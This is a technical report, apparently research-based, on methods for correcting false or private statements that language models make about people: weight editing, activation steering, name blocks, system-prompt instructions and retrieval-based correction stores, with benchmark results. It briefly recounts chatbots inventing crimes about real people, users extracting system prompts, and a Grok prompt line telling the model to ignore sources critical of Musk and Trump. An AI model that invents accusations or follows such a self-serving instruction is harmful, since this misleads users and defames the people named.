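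Much of the early evidence comes from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 deliberately false statements that Meng and colleagues built. False targets make the test harder because the model initially gives the true answer a higher probability. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. CounterFact also measures locality, meaning whether the edit leaves the model's answers about other subjects that share the old answer unchanged. For example, after an edit that makes the physicist Pierre Curie a medical researcher, the model should still describe another physicist as a physicist.

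By these measures ROME did very well on single edits to GPT-2 XL, with 100% success and 96.4% generalisation. Locality was 75.4%, against 78.1% for the unedited model. In free text, the edited model described Curie as working with "a fellow physician" and inventing the first vaccine, a claim that was not part of the edit. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce plausible new claims that are probably false, which is a serious side effect if the edit is meant to make statements about a person accurate.

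Fang and colleagues later made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100:

| | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Each question compares only two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. ROME and MEMIT scored close to that on locality. AlphaEdit scored much higher but still lost more than 20 percentage points, so its protection of Wikipedia facts did not extend to all the neighbouring subjects in the test.

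CounterFact's locality questions are about other people, so they also miss an important side effect. ROME and MEMIT tie the new value to the person's name and not to the question. If an operator changes Jane Doe's job to "biologist", the model may then rate "biologist" as more likely than her actual birthplace when somebody asks where she was born. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested MEMIT on this kind of case with three models. The edited models gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one in 70–75% of cases for a different question about the same subject, compared with 18–21% for the same question about a different subject.

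This is roughly what the algebra predicts, because the key is the same whatever the user asks about Jane Doe. The test compares probabilities, so the result does not mean that a user would see "biologist" as her birthplace three times out of four. Ye and colleagues also found that recent models in ordinary chat use often handled an edited fact fluently, even in complex questions. Still, an operator who corrects one fact about a person should test the other facts about that person before anything else.

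### When the model answers freely

Many of the high scores in the editing literature depend on giving the model help during testing that a real user would never give. For *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues collected 19,249 ordinary questions and edited models to correct the ones they had answered wrongly. Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%, but with realistic testing, six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama 2 7B. That average includes especially low scores from GRACE and WISE, which keep corrections in added components. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

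Most of the difference comes from two features of the usual test. First, the test uses teacher forcing, which means it supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer as the model produces the later ones. If the target is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with the wrong first name, the test replaces it with "Horacio" and checks whether "Coppola" follows. Second, the test cuts off the answer at the length of the target, so anything the model would have written next is not scored.

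Yang and colleagues removed these and other advantages one after another, using 3,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B:

| Test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| The usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| With an instruction before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Also without teacher forcing | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Also with another model judging the answer as right or wrong | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Also letting the answer run to its natural end | 55.6% | 52.9% |

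The last step causes the largest drop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". This matters more for a person who has complained about a false statement than for a quiz question, because an answer that starts with the correction and then adds a new falsehood may be no better than the original.

Single edits scored higher in Singh's tests, where GPT-J also answered freely. AlphaEdit succeeded in 89% of 147 CounterFact cases, and ROME and MEMIT in 84% each. But Singh counts an answer as correct if it contains the target anywhere, so any false statements the model adds do not lower the score. The results roughly match the 78% and 70% that Yang and colleagues found before they allowed longer answers.

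In 2026, edits still often fail when a question is reworded. *KLOD* (2026) reports that, in free-form answers from Llama 3 8B after 3,000 edits, three of the methods it compares produced the target answer almost every time with the original wording, but only 48–56% of the time with a rephrased question. Of these three, the method that did the least damage to the model's general abilities was the weakest on rephrasings. Its ability score was 60.8, against 62.1 for the unedited model, while the other two fell to about 42. An operator may have to choose between a correction that works for more wordings and a model that still works well for everyone else.

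*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also warns that teacher forcing overstates how usable an edited fact is, and reports results for freely generated answers alongside the conventional scores. A claim that an edit succeeded means little without knowing which kind of test was used.

### What happens after thousands of edits

Requests from individuals arrive one by one, so the obvious procedure is to edit the model for each request. Each edit slightly shifts the output for every key that overlaps with the edited one, and the shifts add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) showed this for ROME and MEMIT. As edits accumulated, the models got more and more neighbouring facts wrong and lost earlier edits, although ROME lost almost three times as many as MEMIT.

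Under realistic testing, Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME and MEMIT had success rates of at most 0.2% on all three models tested. When they instead made 100 edits with MEMIT in five batches of 20, the first batch had lost much of its effect by the end. Singh saw ROME fail completely within 25 edits, whereas MEMIT kept all its edits in the same test on GPT-J. Hossain and Kagal (2025) report in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* that ROME degrades a model faster when the edit targets are more complex.

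AlphaEdit lasts longer. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments with the published code, confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits, and then carried on to 10,000. These are the success rates on CounterFact:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
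| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models performed at chance. GPT-J then recovered almost completely, which is hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this is an evaluation error. The exact threshold is therefore not very reliable, but other measures also got worse. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its ability to distinguish requests it should refuse from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

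Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models produced incoherent text despite excellent probability scores. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, probably because their layers are built differently. An operator therefore can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

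If a chatbot company received as many requests as Google does for its search results, about 47,000 a month, and only one in ten led to an edit, it would pass 10,000 edits in a little over two months. *HiEdit* (2026) found that long sequences of edits with older methods damaged the earliest ones most, so a correction that worked in January could stop working by summer because of later corrections for other people.

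One person can also need several edits, one for each invented claim, as in Robby Starbuck's case. In ROME, all edits about one person share nearly the same key, and a key can have only one value, so the second edit's value has to encode both corrections. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for repeated edits to the same subject. In its tests of consecutive edits, the method's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B was 67.3% after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40. It scored higher than the methods it was compared with at 20 edits, but it is still far from reliable.

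Research in 2026 has made long sequences of edits much more stable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, trace the collapse to repeated edits gradually disrupting a few dominant directions in the weight matrices that the model's general abilities depend on. Protecting these directions preserved much of the models' ability through up to 20,000 edits. HiEdit, which chooses different layers for different facts, kept both early and recent edits working after 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) identifies a normalisation step that several durable methods share. This step can allow early edits to make later ones more stable, and removing it causes performance to collapse immediately.

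*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compared 10,000 edits made in sequence with 10,000 made in a single batch. Leading sequential methods deteriorated, while the batch remained effective. The paper also gives a sequential method that produces exactly the same model as one batch containing all the edits so far. An operator who keeps the original weights could get a similar effect by reapplying the full list of corrections to them whenever a new one is added. That would avoid the accumulated damage, but the operator would have to keep a permanent list of the people who complained and what the model should now say about them.

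## How does steering a model's activations change what it says about a person?

Activation steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it avoids the damage that accumulates with repeated weight edits. While the model processes a text, a program adds a list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the activations in one or more layers. The later layers then compute from the altered activations.

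Activation steering comes from research on how language models represent concepts. It rests on the hypothesis that a concept such as truthfulness or refusal corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. If so, texts that involve the concept should shift the activations in much the same way, whatever else they are about. Someone who finds the direction can move the activations along it and see whether the output changes.

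Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PSA*, set out the usual recipe. It needs a set of prompts *p*, each with one completion *c*⁺ that shows the wanted behaviour and one completion *c*⁻ that shows the opposite. A program runs the model on both, records a layer's activations *h* at the last token, and averages the differences over all *n* prompts:

*v* = (1/*n*) Σ [*h*(*p*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ⁺) − *h*(*p*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ⁻)]

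When a user asks something, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations at each token *t*:

*h̃*ₜ = *h*ₜ + λ*v*

The number λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes towards the opposite behaviour.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (1, 4) when the model declines a question and (3, 1) when it answers. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector towards declining, (−2, 3). Adding half of this vector (λ = 0.5) changes activations of (4, 2) to (3, 3.5). In the last layer, such a shift raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others by roughly the same amounts whatever the question was. In an earlier layer, the effect is harder to predict because the remaining layers still process the shifted activations.

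The prompts cover many subjects, so details specific to any one subject mostly average out. The vector therefore represents a general behaviour well but a particular person poorly.

### Splitting activations into features

A single activation usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, which makes the raw numbers hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites a layer's activations *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

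*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *a*ⱼ(*x*) *d*ⱼ

Each direction *d*ⱼ is a feature, *a*ⱼ(*x*) is the strength of that feature in this text, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for each active feature, so most strengths are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts in which it is active. To steer with one feature, a program adds a multiple of its direction to *x*, giving *x* + α*d*ⱼ.

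*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses an autoencoder with 32,768 features, exactly 50 of them active at a time, to study Qwen3-1.7B. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations under study, so the model may still represent a concept for which the autoencoder has no feature.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the problem of false statements about people. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they looked for features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it cannot.

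They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights, complete facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between. Then they scored each feature by how often it was active at the last token of the name:

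*s* = share of unknown names with the feature active − share of known names with the feature active

A feature that is active for 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. Ferrando and colleagues wanted a feature that worked for all four kinds of name, so they chose the one whose lowest score across the four was highest. They chose a feature for known names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the "known" feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and the "unknown" feature was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

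The researchers tested whether the features affect answers by asking the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model declined some of them. Raising the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of them, while raising the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but invented an answer when the "known" feature was raised. In another, raising the "unknown" feature made it decline a question about a famous player.

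Ferrando and colleagues also removed the "unknown" direction altogether. They changed every weight matrix W that adds to the activations, so that its output no longer had any part along the direction *d* (a row of numbers with length 1):

W_new = W − W*d*ᵀ*d*

Refusals fell sharply. The 9-billion-weight model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave similar but weaker results throughout.

The "unknown" feature seems to interrupt recall. Attention in the later layers normally picks out the relevant attribute, and raising the feature made that attention focus less on the name, even when the name was known. Steering did not change the weights that produce the attribute, so the fact was still available to the model once the steering stopped.

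### Does a model decline by default?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. In its account, the model declines questions by default, and features for familiar things inhibit this default so that it can answer. In a test described in IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined to answer about a made-up person, Michael Batkin, until the researchers injected signals of familiarity.

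This account could explain some false statements about people. According to VentureBeat, the model can invent an answer when a name is familiar to it but it lacks specific information about the person. This could easily happen with a local politician who appears in a few news articles. The explanation fits Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case less well, because he had no public profile, so a model that declines by default should have declined to answer. His name, or something he had typed earlier, may have activated the familiarity features anyway, but nobody has tested this.

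Some models do not decline by default. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly and declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. It always produced an answer to questions about obscure older facts, and two thirds of those answers did not count as correct. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to the training that follows pretraining. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise names, reports the same division among the models it tested, with some often answering "unknown" for little-known names and others always writing a confident biography.

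An operator can still steer a model of the second kind towards declining to answer. Kazei found a direction that separated Qwen3-1.7B's refusals from its wrong answers and added it to the activations once, at the last token before the reply. The table shows how the model then responded to 30 questions it had answered wrongly and 30 it had answered correctly. Steering strength is given relative to the average size of the activations.

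| Strength | Wrong answers that now open like a refusal | Wrong answers that become refusals | Correct answers that stay correct | Correct answers that become wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% | 87% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% | 57% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% | 53% | 33% |

Most steered replies began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff" and then gave an answer anyway. Making the model start with those words, without changing its activations, produced about as many real refusals as steering did. A disclaimer followed by a false accusation is hardly better than the accusation alone. Steering at a strength of 0.9 also made nearly a third of the correct answers wrong (right half of the table).

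Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so their figure of almost 100% may include some replies that went on to invent an answer. But they also steered at the name itself, which could work better than a single push just before the reply. When Kazei steered Gemma 2 2B, a very strong push turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals. Pushes no larger than the activations themselves turned 30–40% into refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions.

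### Aiming at one person

The "unknown" feature is active for any unfamiliar name, and refusal also seems to work similarly across subjects. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) identified the parts of Llama 3.1 8B most involved in refusing each of five kinds of harmful request. On average across pairs of these kinds, 57% of the parts selected for either kind were selected for both, compared with about 11% expected by chance.

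If an operator added the "unknown" direction to every conversation, the model would decline questions about everybody. Looking for a feature that represents only the person who complained would rarely help, because an autoencoder with tens of thousands of features cannot have one for each private individual.

Conditional steering tries to solve this by adding the vector only when the text seems to concern the right subject. An early version, CAST, compares the model's current activations with a condition learned from labelled prompts. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, built a variant that needs only one example. Put simply, a program summarises the activations for the user's text as a list *q* and compares it with a stored key *k*:

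*h* → *h* + α*gv*, where *g* = 1 if cos(*q*, *k*) > θ, and *g* = 0 otherwise

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The threshold θ sets how similar they must be for the program to steer the answer. In the earlier editing example, the person to correct had the key (1, 0) and a similar person had (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the program would steer answers about both people. With 0.9, it would leave the second person alone but might miss some questions about the first, because a different wording changes *q*. ROME would apply 80% of the first person's correction to the second person, whereas this rule applies all of it or none.

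Jumle's version was selective in a fairly easy test. On 50 unrelated prompts, about 98% of replies were identical, token for token, to those of the unsteered model. Without the condition, only 6–10% were. But the prompts were not about people with similar names, and the keys represented conversation topics rather than people, so the test gives little evidence about whether the method could distinguish two people called Jane Doe.

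Jumle also tested only one stored item at a time. The condition was met at some point in about 4% of the unrelated prompts, which is tolerable for one person's correction. If an operator had 100 such conditions and their errors were independent, about 98% of unrelated prompts would trigger at least one. A real system would need much stricter thresholds, but then the corrections would fail to trigger on more questions about the people who had complained. The same trade-off applies to corrections kept outside the model.

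### From silence to a correct fact

An operator can make a model decline a question without supplying any information about the person. Correcting an answer is harder, because the model must already have the right information or be given it. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B along the direction that separated its correct answers from the others. Few answers changed, most of the changes involved the same handful of borderline questions, and there was no sign that the direction supplied missing facts.

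Jumle tested directly whether a steering vector can store a fact, using 12 facts such as "My dog's name is Pepper" and versions of Qwen3.5 with 2 and 9 billion weights. Jumle ran each model on a few ordinary requests, with and without the statement before them, and stored the average difference in activations as a vector. In a later conversation without the statement, this vector was added back to the model's activations.

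With the statement in the prompt, the smaller model used the fact properly in 96% of its replies to tasks that needed it, and the larger model did so in 98%. With the vector, the best results were 15% and 12%. Doubling the vector's strength did not help. More than 85% of replies then mentioned the fact without using it properly, mostly in loops such as "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The vector also never improved answers to yes/no questions such as "Is my dog called Pepper?". Both models answered these correctly half the time with neither the vector nor the statement, and 94% of the time with the statement in the prompt.

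Jumle's explanation is that attention normally computes what a statement implies for each new question. A stored vector is a fixed average over a few earlier requests, so it loses whatever depends on the question and mostly encodes the word to produce. When Jumle checked which words the vector favoured at each layer, "Pepper" and its counterparts reached the top ten only in about the last sixth of the network.

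Steering with a negative statement could have the opposite of the intended effect, which matters for corrections. Jumle stored dislikes such as "I can't stand jazz music" and compared several ways of making the vector. When the program subtracted the activations for similar dislikes (of rock, classical music and so on), the steered model recommended jazz. The same reversal happened with every dislike in the test. Subtracting only the unprompted activations usually had the same result. The vector discouraged jazz only when the program subtracted the activations for the opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan".

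Many corrections are negative statements. A vector made from "Jane Doe was never convicted of fraud" might make the model more likely to mention fraud, especially if the operator compared it with similar sentences about other crimes. Subtracting the activations for the false accusation would probably be safer. This is an extrapolation, because Jumle did not test accusations and stored only statements about the user, not a third person. The models also came from a single family. The finding that vectors store facts badly is better supported, since judges from several model families agreed on it.

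Some vectors can encode a fact, but they take more work to make. ROME, for example, computes a change to a layer's output before it edits the weights. An operator could store this change and add it whenever the person's name appears, instead of writing it into the weights, and should get much the same answer to the original question. The model would probably also bring up the new value in answer to other questions about the same person, as it tends to after a ROME edit.

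### Suppressing memorised text and personal details

When someone complains about private but true information, the operator may only want the model to stop reproducing it. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B for the opening lines of 40 famous novels and measured how much of the real text it reproduced. In 100 runs, they steered the model using randomly chosen features at three depths, with strengths from −100 to 100. The overlap with the real text dropped markedly once the strength passed 50 in either direction.

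They could not find any particular feature responsible for the drop. Apparently almost any strong disturbance makes it harder for a model to recite, so the result does not show that steering can target one memorised text. The disturbance also affected everything else the model wrote. Suri and colleagues had it paraphrase sentences and compared the results with reference versions. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when another language model finds the text less probable:

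| Steered layer | Paraphrase score (METEOR, higher is better) | Perplexity relative to the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 1 |
| 31 | 21.9 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 17.6 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 13.9 | 2.17 |

Suri and colleagues describe the loss of quality as slight, which is fair for some reasoning tests. Steering layer 31 left those scores close to normal, but the paraphrase score fell by a third even at that layer. Another danger is that a steered model can stop reciting a text about a person and make something up instead. In one of their examples, a steered model asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter novel wrote that Mr. Dursley "treated his family like animals", which is not in the real opening.

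Steering against a type of information is more precise. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on emails from the American company Enron and asked for people's email addresses in 13,200 prompts. Gemma 2 2B gave the right address in response to 5.15% of the prompts. Switching off the 2,000 features most active on email addresses reduced this to 0.01%, and the model's average score on three question-answering tests fell only from 58.5% to 58.1%. Steering away from email addresses reduced the rate to zero, but the effect on the test score depended on the vector. The score was 58.0% with a direction from a trained classifier and 53.8% with a strong push along the simple difference between average activations.

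Frikha and colleagues counted only correct email addresses, so a model that invented a wrong address for someone would have passed. The method suppresses email addresses in general, whether or not anyone has objected to them, so it may also stop the model from giving users a company's public contact address. The three tests of general knowledge, science and physical reasoning would not detect this.

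Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, subtracted learned directions for email addresses, phone numbers and names from the activations of GPT-Neo, a small older model. In most settings, this reduced the number of real personal details in its output by a factor of between 1.08 and 5; at 1.08, more than nine tenths of them still appeared. In some others, nearly all of them disappeared, but the text got worse. *SALT* (2025) applies the difference of averages to private information in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, where an operator who checks only final answers could miss it.

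### Reliability and duration

Jumle notes that earlier studies found the effects of steering to vary across prompts and concepts, so a vector that works for one question may not work for the next. The right strength also differs between models. Kazei used pushes of 2,000 units on Gemma 2 2B, but 300 were too many for Llama 3.2 3B. An operator would therefore have to tune and test each vector again after replacing the model. Most of these experiments used open models with at most 9 billion weights, and Ferrando and colleagues saw weaker effects in their larger models, so it is uncertain how well the methods would work in the chatbots most people use.

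Steering vectors can create a privacy problem. Goel and colleagues showed that an outsider could tell with reasonably high accuracy whether a particular example was used to make a vector. They address this by limiting how much each example can contribute and then adding random noise. This protects single examples in a large collection, but it would do less for a vector made entirely from examples about one person, because the other examples could still reveal information about that person.

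Steering lasts only while the operator applies it. If a software update drops the vector, or if someone runs a copy of the model without it, the old answer can return. But an operator can withdraw a faulty correction at once, and corrections for different people do not accumulate in the weights as they do with weight editing. Whether a change that the operator can switch off could count as erasure is a legal question. An operator can make the change permanent by editing the weights to remove a direction, as Ferrando and colleagues did, but the edited weights then affect answers about everyone.

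## Can a correction be kept outside the model's weights?

An operator can also correct a model's answers without changing its weights. The methods range from filters that block a name to stored corrections that a program consults when a question seems to match one.

### Blocking a name

Martin Bernklau spent years reporting on court cases around Tübingen, Germany. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it presented the articles on his culture blog. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, the chatbot attributed crimes from cases he had covered to Bernklau himself. It described him as a convicted child abuser who had escaped from a psychiatric hospital and exploited grieving women as an undertaker. It also gave his address and phone number.

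Prosecutors rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint because no real person had written the accusations. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the false claims disappeared after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, but returned a few days later. Bernklau then told The Register, in *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024), that Copilot now seemed to block his name completely, although its answers had been changing daily, even hourly, for three months. Ibrahim's *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (2026) describes a retired journalist whose story matches Bernklau's and whose legal action initially failed.

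Blocking one name does not fix the underlying error, which can also affect other people. When Bernklau entered the name of a criminal judge he knew, Copilot presented the judge as the perpetrator in a case the judge had decided a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI has used name blocks too. Around the start of December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer". 404 Media found that typing the name anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation, produced an error message. If the name came up in an answer, ChatGPT stopped partway and deleted what it had written, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The same happened with a few other names, including Brian Hood, the Australian whistleblower, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment.

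OpenAI also blocked the name of Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. He asked the company why, and described its answer in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). The block was a patch from early 2023 that used a list of names. OpenAI added names to the list after privacy requests, or when the model kept inventing things about someone. Zittrain had never complained, but his name was apparently added because an employee had checked what ChatGPT wrote about a few professors and disliked the result. "David Mayer" was on the list by mistake, and OpenAI removed it.

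Willison (2024) notes that the block affected only the ChatGPT apps, not the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models. Users of those companies' products could therefore still have seen a false statement about Hood.

A block removes the person from the model's answers. Magnussen and Böhme point out that a journalist like Bernklau may lose readers and possible employers as a result. Turley complained in the Deccan Herald article *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* that he was falsely named and then "effectively erased".

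Blocking a name also causes problems for other people who share it, though they never asked for the block. One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023, already had trouble with travel and bank transfers because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the block. Another report in the AI Incident Database gives the example of a teacher with a student called David Mayer, whose class list ChatGPT would refuse to sort. It adds that a website owner could put a blocked name on a page to stop ChatGPT from processing that page.

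A narrower filter could target only the false claim, for instance by blocking any sentence that contains both "Bernklau" and "convicted". But the model can phrase the accusation in many other ways, and the filter would also block a sentence that denies it.

### Instructions before the conversation

An operator can instead add an instruction to the system prompt, the text that the product places before every conversation. The instruction could state that Martin Bernklau is a journalist who reported on these crimes and did not commit them. Unlike a block, this leaves the model free to write about him. However, the model may not follow the instruction every time, and the prompt grows with each correction. If operators added 4,700 corrections a month, the rate assumed earlier for weight edits, and each took 50 tokens, the model would have to process 2.8 million extra tokens for every question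 after a year. Users also sometimes extract system prompts, so a long list of corrections could expose the people on it and the accusations against them.

The same tool can serve the operator's own interests. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found a one-sentence instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The public learned of it only because users had extracted the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

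Zittrain argues in his essay for the Berkman Klein Center that companies should disclose such interventions because they can involve social and moral judgements. Lumen, a database at the center, records changes that Google makes to its search results after legal demands, mostly over copyright, but it does not yet cover privacy requests. A similar record for chatbots would have to show that a correction exists without repeating the false claim to its readers.

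### Giving the model a corrected record

A program can also look up information about a person when somebody asks, and add it to the prompt for that one question. This is called retrieval, and web search is its most familiar form. It has corrected an answer in at least one real case. When a writer for The Decoder asked Copilot who Bernklau was, Copilot used a German broadcaster's report on his case to answer, correctly, that a chatbot had falsely labelled him a convicted child molester. The name block was evidently not in force at the time. Copilot also cited several irrelevant videos, including one about the Nuremberg trials.

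This correction depended on press coverage. Bernklau had hesitated to go to the press because that would spread the slander, and even the accurate answer connects his name with the accusations. If someone's case never made the news, the search would find no such report. For those people, an operator could keep its own collection of corrected records, perhaps a short statement agreed with each person.

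Retrieval can cause errors too. Bernklau told The Register that Copilot had found a play about the mass murderer Fritz Haarmann on his blog and named him as its author. Supplying more correct articles does not help if the model confuses the reporter with the defendant while processing them, as heise online also points out. A correction record would have to state explicitly that Bernklau was the reporter.

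In-context knowledge editing (IKE), a method from 2023, is meant to make a model more likely to use the fact it is given. Hossain and Kagal describe it as adding a series of demonstrations to the prompt. To correct Jane Doe's job, a program would put the new fact, "Jane Doe is a biologist", before the user's question, together with examples built around other facts. Some examples repeat a new fact, some use it to answer a reworded question, and others keep the original answers to unrelated questions so that the model does not apply the new fact everywhere. IKE needs no training, but the examples lengthen the prompt, and anyone who can use the model without the added text still gets the old answer.

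Singh compared retrieval with several editing methods on RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it and leaves other facts about the same subject unchanged. With 100 edits, retrieval had the best combined score on both models tested, 0.40 on GPT-J and 0.44 on Qwen2.5 7B, but it still failed on more than half of the test. The next best scores were 0.34 and 0.29, and ROME reached 0.13 and 0.15. Retrieval probably does well because the model can use the retrieved record while it computes the answer.

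### Deciding whether a correction applies

Retrieval and IKE don't specify how a program decides which correction, if any, applies to a question. Several methods build this decision into the system.

SERAC, from 2022, stores each correction as text. A small model called a scope classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls under each stored correction. If the highest estimate is above 50%, a second small model answers using the question and that correction. Otherwise the main model answers as usual.

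GRACE, from 2023, works with activations. For each correction it stores a key *k*, which is the list of activations that the original question produced in one layer, along with a replacement *v* and a radius ε. When a new question produces activations *h* in that layer, the program finds the nearest key and applies this rule:

if ‖*h* − *k*‖ ≤ ε, replace the layer's output with *v*; otherwise leave it alone

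If a new correction lies close to an old one with a different answer, the program shrinks both radii so that the areas they cover do not overlap.

WISE, from 2024, copies one of the model's feed-forward matrices, W, and trains the corrections into the copy, W′. The original matrix stays as it was. For each question the program compares what the two matrices do with the same input *k*:

if ‖W′*k* − W*k*‖ > ε, use the copy; otherwise use the original

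Training makes this difference large for the corrected questions and keeps it small for others.

INLAY, which Singh published in August 2026, keeps corrections in a table. Each row contains a numerical summary of a question, computed by a separate language model trained to recognise paraphrases, and the tokens of the correct answer. When a user asks something, the program finds the most similar row and checks whether its similarity exceeds a threshold, whether it is more similar than the second-best row by a margin, and whether the question concerns the stored relation as well as the stored person.

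Suppose one row says that Jane Doe's job is "biologist", the threshold is 0.80 and the margin is 0.10. With invented similarities, five questions might turn out like this:

| Question | Best row | Second-best row | Same relation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does Jane Doe do for a living? | 0.91 | 0.55 | Yes | Correctly applied |
| Where was Jane Doe born? | 0.84 | 0.50 | No | Correctly left alone |
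| Who is the Doe who studies frogs? | 0.71 | 0.52 | Yes | Missed |
| What is Jane Dow's job? | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes | Wrongly applied |
| What is Jane Doe's job? (with a row for another Jane Doe) | 0.95 | 0.94 | Yes | Missed |

Moving the threshold involves the same trade-off as in conditional steering. No threshold separates Jane Dow from Jane Doe here, because the question about the wrong person is more similar to the stored question than a paraphrase of the stored question is.

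If all three checks succeed, INLAY raises the score of each answer token in turn until it is the most probable. If "criminal" scored 3 and "journalist" 2, adding 6 to the score of "journalist" would raise its probability from 27% to 99%. If any check fails, INLAY adds nothing and the output matches the original model's.

The change comes at the end of the computation, so INLAY can output the stored answer but the model can't reason from it. For longer corrections, Singh's system retrieves a paragraph and the model answers from that. In a test with such paragraphs, it found the right entry 98.6% of the time and answered 87% of the questions correctly.

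Singh also reports the conventional scores on CounterFact, with one correction stored at a time for INLAY. The tests used 1,000 to 5,000 edits, depending on the method and model:

| | GPT-J: success | Generalisation | Locality | Qwen2.5 7B: success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.8% | 75.7% | 69.9% | 99.7% | 55.4% | 94.9% |
| Retrieval | 85.5% | 46.4% | 46.1% | 79.8% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
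| GRACE | 0% | 0.6% | 100% | 0% | 0.6% | 100% |
| WISE | 100% | 44.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 85.5% | 100% |
| INLAY | 99.8% | 87.1% | 82.6% | 100% | 87.8% | 82.3% |

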